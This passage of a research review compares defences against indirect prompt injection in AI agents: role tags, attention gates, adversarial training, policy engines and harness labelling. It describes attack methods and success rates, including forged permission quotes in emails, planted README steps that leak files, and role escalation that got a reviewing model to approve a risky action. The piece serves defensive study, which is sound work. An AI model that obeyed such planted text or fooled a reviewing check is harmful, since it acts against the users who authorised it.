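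The last figure is seven cases out of 80, so the true rate could be half or twice as high. All the AgentDojo runs also repeated the user's request after the untrusted text, a simple extra defence. The Qwen model was about as useful after training as before. It completed 90.7% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, compared with 89.7% before training, and its AgentDyn completion rate stayed at 71.7%.

So role tags can resist strong black-box attacks without the loss on AgentDyn that the gates caused, at least on a different, newer model. Chen and colleagues mostly set aside attackers who have the weights, arguing that gradient attacks produce unreadable text that a filter can catch. They found better resistance to GCG but didn't test a white-box attack redesigned around SecPO, and the gates did worst against that kind of attack.

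When models were trained on fixed attacks, gates did much better than role tags against learned attackers, so the form of the label mattered. But adversarial training improved role tags so much that gates might add little. Nobody has combined gates with adversarial training, although Chen and colleagues say their recipe would work with architectural labels.

### Production models in 2026

The companies behind the leading commercial models haven't published a built-in label beyond role tags, so their models' results give some idea of how far training can go. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and usually also keep the agent from mentioning it to the user.

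Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are shares of all attempts, including weak ones, so they look lower than the rates in the earlier tables. People successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks continued at a roughly steady rate.

Open-weight models, including Meta's SecAlign-70B, were generally easier to attack than the Claude and GPT models. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and concluded that model family and training mattered more. The attack strategy with the highest success rate imitated the agent's own reasoning. A single template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

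The competition gave attackers unusual help, since they could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers also switched off the separate filters that companies often run alongside their models. But attackers had only one turn to plant text.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. With a sample this small, the true success rate could still be about 2%. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

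OpenAI's figures are similar. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's October results for GPT-6 Sol, nearly 3% of indirect injections got through, but only 0.01% of direct ones did. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, describes an automated attacker, trained by self-play, that the company uses to find weaknesses and make its models more robust. OpenAI said then that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

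Attacks still succeed in stronger or longer tests. Shilov and colleagues tried their attackers on GPT-5.6-Luna, another OpenAI model. Those that had practised on GPT-OSS succeeded at most 6% of the time at medium reasoning effort, but one that had practised on Luna itself succeeded 36% of the time. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security, reports successful attacks during long business tasks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

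These models set a demanding standard for built-in labels. A label that cuts one attacker's success rate against an old open model from 99% to 1% is useful, but it may add much less to a model that its developer has already hardened against automated attackers.

### An experiment that could settle it

These results don't allow a fair comparison between built-in labels and labels outside the model. Researchers tested both on AgentDojo, but they ran CaMeL and FIDES with GPT-4o, o1, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, and the built-in labels with Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen. Differences in utility could come from the models as easily as from the defences.

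A better experiment would start from one open model that uses tools well and train six versions of it, one for each combination of three labels (role tags alone, a vector added at every layer as in AIR, or attention gates) and two kinds of training (SecAlign's fixed attacks or SecPO's adversarial ones). The researchers would adjust all six to complete about the same share of AgentDyn tasks, so that no version could gain security by ignoring useful data. They would also run the original model inside FIDES on the same tasks.

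The researchers would then test every version against a learned attacker, trained from scratch on that version in several separate runs, and against a white-box attack redesigned for its particular label. Human attackers with full knowledge of the defence should also try to break it. If a learned attacker never succeeded during training, the researchers would need to start it on a weakened version of the same defence, such as one with gates at half strength, and gradually increase the difficulty.

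The researchers could test whether the protection comes from the label by repeating the attacks with the planted text labelled as trusted and its wording unchanged. If the attacks then succeeded much more often, the model would be relying on the label. If they still failed, it would be recognising the wording of attacks, which an attacker can change.

If about the same number of attacks succeeded with each of the three labels after adversarial training, there would be little reason to alter the architecture, and developers could focus on training and on software outside the model. If the gates or the added vectors still reduced successful attacks severalfold, at the same utility and against attacks redesigned to beat them, built-in labels would be worth adding even to well-trained models.

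## Whether trusted and untrusted are the right labels to enforce

Even a perfectly enforced label is useful only if it marks the right distinction. Most of the designs described so far treat the user's text as instructions and outside text as data. But people often want an agent to act on outside text. They may ask it to work through an online to-do list or pay travel refunds that the department head has approved.

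Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that separating instructions from data lets some attacks through and also blocks legitimate information. For example, an email might request a refund and mention that the department head has approved it. This claim isn't an instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions will miss it, even though it could cost the company money if false. A system that lets nothing in the email affect its actions is safe from a false claim, but it also ignores a true one.

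### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose judging an agent's actions by contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. Under this theory, information should be passed on only in ways that fit the norms of the setting. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Each norm specifies the sender, the receiver, the person the information concerns, the type of information, and the conditions for passing it on, such as consent.

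In the refund example, the condition is the department head's approval, and an attacker who invents that approval gives the agent a false value for the condition. Ordinary injections also supply false values. For example, the words "system message" in a web page give a false value for the sender. An agent that gets all five values right still has to judge whether the action is legitimate, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement with arguments about urgency or harm.

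### Attacks that change the context

To test current defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ in one clause, which either claims that the user's assistant already has permission to reply or makes a neutral remark. The table shows how often each model sent a reply, in percent. The rate should be zero when the user asked only for a summary and close to 100 when the user asked for replies.

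| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, false claim | Replies requested, neutral email | Replies requested, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8 | 54.0 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1 | 88.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

SecAlign's training made the model worse at staying within the limits of the request. But the false claim raised the sending rate by only three or four points, so in most of the errors, models replied to harmless emails without being deceived. The system prompt also allowed the agent to send email when "appropriate", which may have encouraged these replies.

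Two versions of Prompt Guard, a classifier that detects injections, performed close to chance at telling the two kinds of email apart, with AUROCs of 43% and 59%. The emails contain none of the phrases that such classifiers are trained to detect, and a classifier that reads only the email has no access to what the user has authorised.

In a harder test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the attacker and the target. The attacker rewrote the emails until the target sent a reply the user hadn't authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The same rewritten emails worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. Most often, the rewritten email appeared to quote an earlier message in which the user gave permission.

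This result is better evidence of a flaw in the models than in the labels. The application receives the quotation inside someone else's email, so it can correctly label the whole message as untrusted. A policy that allowed replies only at the user's own request would have blocked all of these attacks. The models treated outside text as the user's words, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments on role confusion.

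Source labels help less when the sender is someone the user trusts. In another test, the user let an agent handle certain requests from a colleague, who then asked for something the user hadn't permitted. Three models complied 30–36% of the time. After the agent had handled some permitted requests, the rate fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 24% for the other two. The colleague's label was correct throughout, but it didn't specify what the colleague could ask for.

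### Does the impossibility argument apply to fixed permissions?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem concerns two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the department head really approved the refund, and in the other, an attacker made up the approval. If the agent pays with probability $p$ when it sees this evidence, then

$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{pays the false claim}}+\underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{refuses the genuine claim}}=1$$

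An agent that pays 30% of such claims pays 30% of the false ones and refuses 70% of the genuine ones. The proof does not depend on transformers, so it also applies to the external policy engines that Pant and colleagues exempt from their theorem, and to a human clerk who has only the email.

If a system's permissions are fixed in advance so that it never pays a refund because of an email, then $p=0$ and all claims fail, whether false or genuine. The theorem permits this, so an agent can avoid these attacks entirely by giving up some useful actions.

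For many tasks, fixed permissions don't block anything the agent should do. If the user asked only for a summary, sending a reply is wrong regardless of the email's contents. The right decision depends only on the user's request, which the attacker can't change, so the theorem's two situations can't arise. They arise when the user makes an action depend on a fact that the system can't check. Looking up the approval in the company's records, or asking the department head, would remove the ambiguity. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept both limits. They expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy, though their proof doesn't show this.

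Where the ambiguity remains, the better policy depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $q$ be the share of claims that are false, $H$ the cost of paying a false one and $B$ the cost of refusing a genuine one. The expected cost per claim is

$$q\,p\,H+(1-q)(1-p)\,B$$

This is lowest at $p=1$ if $(1-q)B>qH$, and otherwise at $p=0$. If 1% of claims are false, a wrongful payment costs \$1,000 and a wrongful refusal causes \$5 of inconvenience, the agent should refuse, because the expected loss is \$10 from paying and \$4.95 from refusing. If the action only confirms a meeting and a mistake costs \$20, the agent should go ahead. A lenient policy may attract more attackers, though, which would raise $q$.

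### Following a README

The hardest case for a trusted/untrusted label is an outside instruction that the user has authorised. For example, if a user asks an agent to install a software package by following the setup instructions in its README, the agent has to obey text written by a stranger.

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in real README files and got a commercial agent to leak private files in up to 85% of trials. None of the 15 people in their user study noticed the planted text, and none of 18 automated defences detected it reliably without too many false alarms. A planted step can have the same source, form and apparent purpose as a genuine one. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes an agent that read a README carefully and then ran its setup script without opening the script first.

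If a hard mask keeps the README from influencing which commands the agent chooses, the agent can't follow the README. The agent could still guess the usual command for a well-known package, but that isn't what the user asked for. If the application relabels the file as trusted, the mask no longer protects against anything in it.

An attention gate leaves the agent some access to the README, but every step in the file has the same label. A gate strong enough to suppress a planted step will therefore tend to suppress genuine steps too. The closest evidence is that Llama-3.3-70B's utility on AgentDyn dropped sharply when it used gates.

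A planner can handle a simple README without ever reading it. Its program could have a quarantined model extract the package's name and then pass that name to an installer, and a policy can check the installer call. But if the README calls for steps that the planner couldn't predict, such as setting up a database, the program must either omit them or run whatever commands the file contains. Running those commands would give control to the file's author, as happened when CaMeL followed the instructions in a banking file.

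All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) require the agent to follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. CaMeL completed none of them with any model tested, and no attack on it succeeded. GPT-4o without a defence completed 53.3% of the tasks, and 37.8% of attacks on it succeeded. Meta-SecAlign completed 55.0%, and 9.0% of attacks on it succeeded, but these were fixed attacks, and adaptive ones have succeeded far more often against it. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which removed one way to authorise an unexpected step.

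*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left to outside text. When the user left the choice of action open, attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 43.3% and 63.9% for the two more closely specified kinds of task. Three systems that restrict tool calls kept the rate at or below 11% for all three kinds. However, on the open tasks, two of them often did this by allowing only tools that read data, which would also prevent an installation.

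### Narrowing the permission

A user who asks an agent to install software hasn't agreed to everything the README's author might ask for. Under the rule in *On Task, Off Track* (2026), outside text may guide the task but can't by itself authorise a departure from it. So the README may specify which package and version to install, but it can't authorise the agent to upload the user's files.

Software can enforce part of this rule for installations. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) requires each package to be the one the developer needs, to come from a trusted source and to have no known unpatched vulnerability. None of these conditions depends on whether the README is trustworthy. Coding agents usually noticed obvious misspellings in package names but almost always accepted untrusted sources. Ordinary software that checked packages before any of their code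 ran caught most of the problems the agents missed.

The check works because installing a package is a narrow, familiar action. The check wouldn't work for an arbitrary command in the same README, and a package can meet all three conditions and still contain undiscovered malicious code. Checking only installer scripts would also miss most of the risk in agent skills, which are bundles of instructions and code that people add to an agent. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) estimates that risky install instructions appear in the main documentation file of 910 skills and in the installer scripts of only 40.

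### Who assigns the label?

All these approaches assume that the application labels text correctly. In a coding agent, the labels come from the harness, the software that builds each prompt, runs the tools and starts other agents. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that six coding harnesses could give text from a file the role of a user or system message.

When one agent delegates work to another, the harness can present the task description as a user message, even though the first agent wrote it and may have copied it from a file. Saved goals and scheduled tasks can also return as user messages. In one test, GPT-5.5 refused a harmful instruction it read in a file, but a second agent using the same model carried out the instruction when it arrived as a user message.

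Ordinary injections failed to achieve most of the 13 harmful goals that He and colleagues tested, but after the change of role, the attacks achieved every goal on all six harnesses. Some harnesses also use a second model to review risky actions. In one case, the reviewing model identified an action as high-risk but approved it because the record appeared to show the user's explicit consent.

The change of role may not explain the whole effect, because the second agent also lacked the earlier conversation, including anything that had made the first agent suspicious. But no defence that relies on the harness's labels can correct such a mistake, because a hard mask, an attention gate or a policy engine would enforce the wrong label.

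He and colleagues rank the roles tool, user and system from lowest to highest, and define an escalation as any step that gives text a higher role than it had when it entered the agent. A harness could prevent this by storing the original role and requiring endorsement before raising it. This is harder when one agent delegates work to another, because the task description may combine the user's request with text from a file. Denning's rule would give the whole description the tool role, so the second agent would receive no request with the user role. The harness could instead pass on the user's original words as a user message and put the first agent's additions in a separate, less trusted message.

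Even without delegation, two files written by the same person can get different roles because of their names. A README that an agent opens with a tool gets the tool role. AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents, enters as user text in Codex and as system-level text in Kimi and OpenCode.

### Finer labels

One label per document is often too coarse. A web page may combine the owner's text with advertisements and customer reviews, so AgentDyn's web pages contain attacks only in advertising banners. With a record of who wrote each part, an application could trust the owner's request to log in without trusting the banner.

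*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) discusses "trust layers", which rank system instructions above user instructions, and user instructions above those in tool data. More layers help when sources conflict, but they don't specify what each source may do. A README's author should be able to choose a package version but not influence any emails, and a single rank can't express both rules.

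Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a similar problem with emails in which a colleague made two requests. The user had authorised one, such as updating a tracker, but not the other, writing to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Both requests came from the same colleague, so a finer source label wouldn't have separated them. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A policy engine could enforce that rule by checking the recipient's address.

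CXI's field-by-field authorisation already makes such distinctions, because it can release a value from an untrusted log for one field and no other. Building them into attention is harder. With ten labels instead of three, Heads of Security would need 100 gates per head instead of nine, or 512,000 in total for Llama-3.3-70B. That is still a small number, but training would need examples of how the labels should interact. A gate also controls only how much attention text receives, not what the model uses it for.

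Model developers rely partly on the model's judgement for cases that ranks don't cover. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes an authority level for each instruction and guidance on filling in details that the user left out. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* added that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Such judgement could help an agent recognise a suspicious step in a README, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

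### The case for a fixed boundary

Defenders of a fixed boundary don't expect it to handle every task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the separation of instructions from data as one component of a secure system. This separation could prevent a large class of injections, although false data could still end up in a tool call's arguments. The NX bit is similarly useful, even though attackers can get around it.

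On this view, the basketball page is the normal case, and the README is an exception that the user has to authorise. Nobody who asks for a summary of a game wants the page to choose the agent's next action, so enforcing a "data only" label there blocks nothing the user wants. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian agree that the separation is justified for simple uses, and they too propose having software check claims that the model can't verify.

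They disagree mainly about how common the exceptions will be. Li and colleagues found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes, whereas every task in AgentDyn does. Those proportions reflect the designers' choices, so neither benchmark measures how often real users want an agent to follow instructions in a stranger's text.
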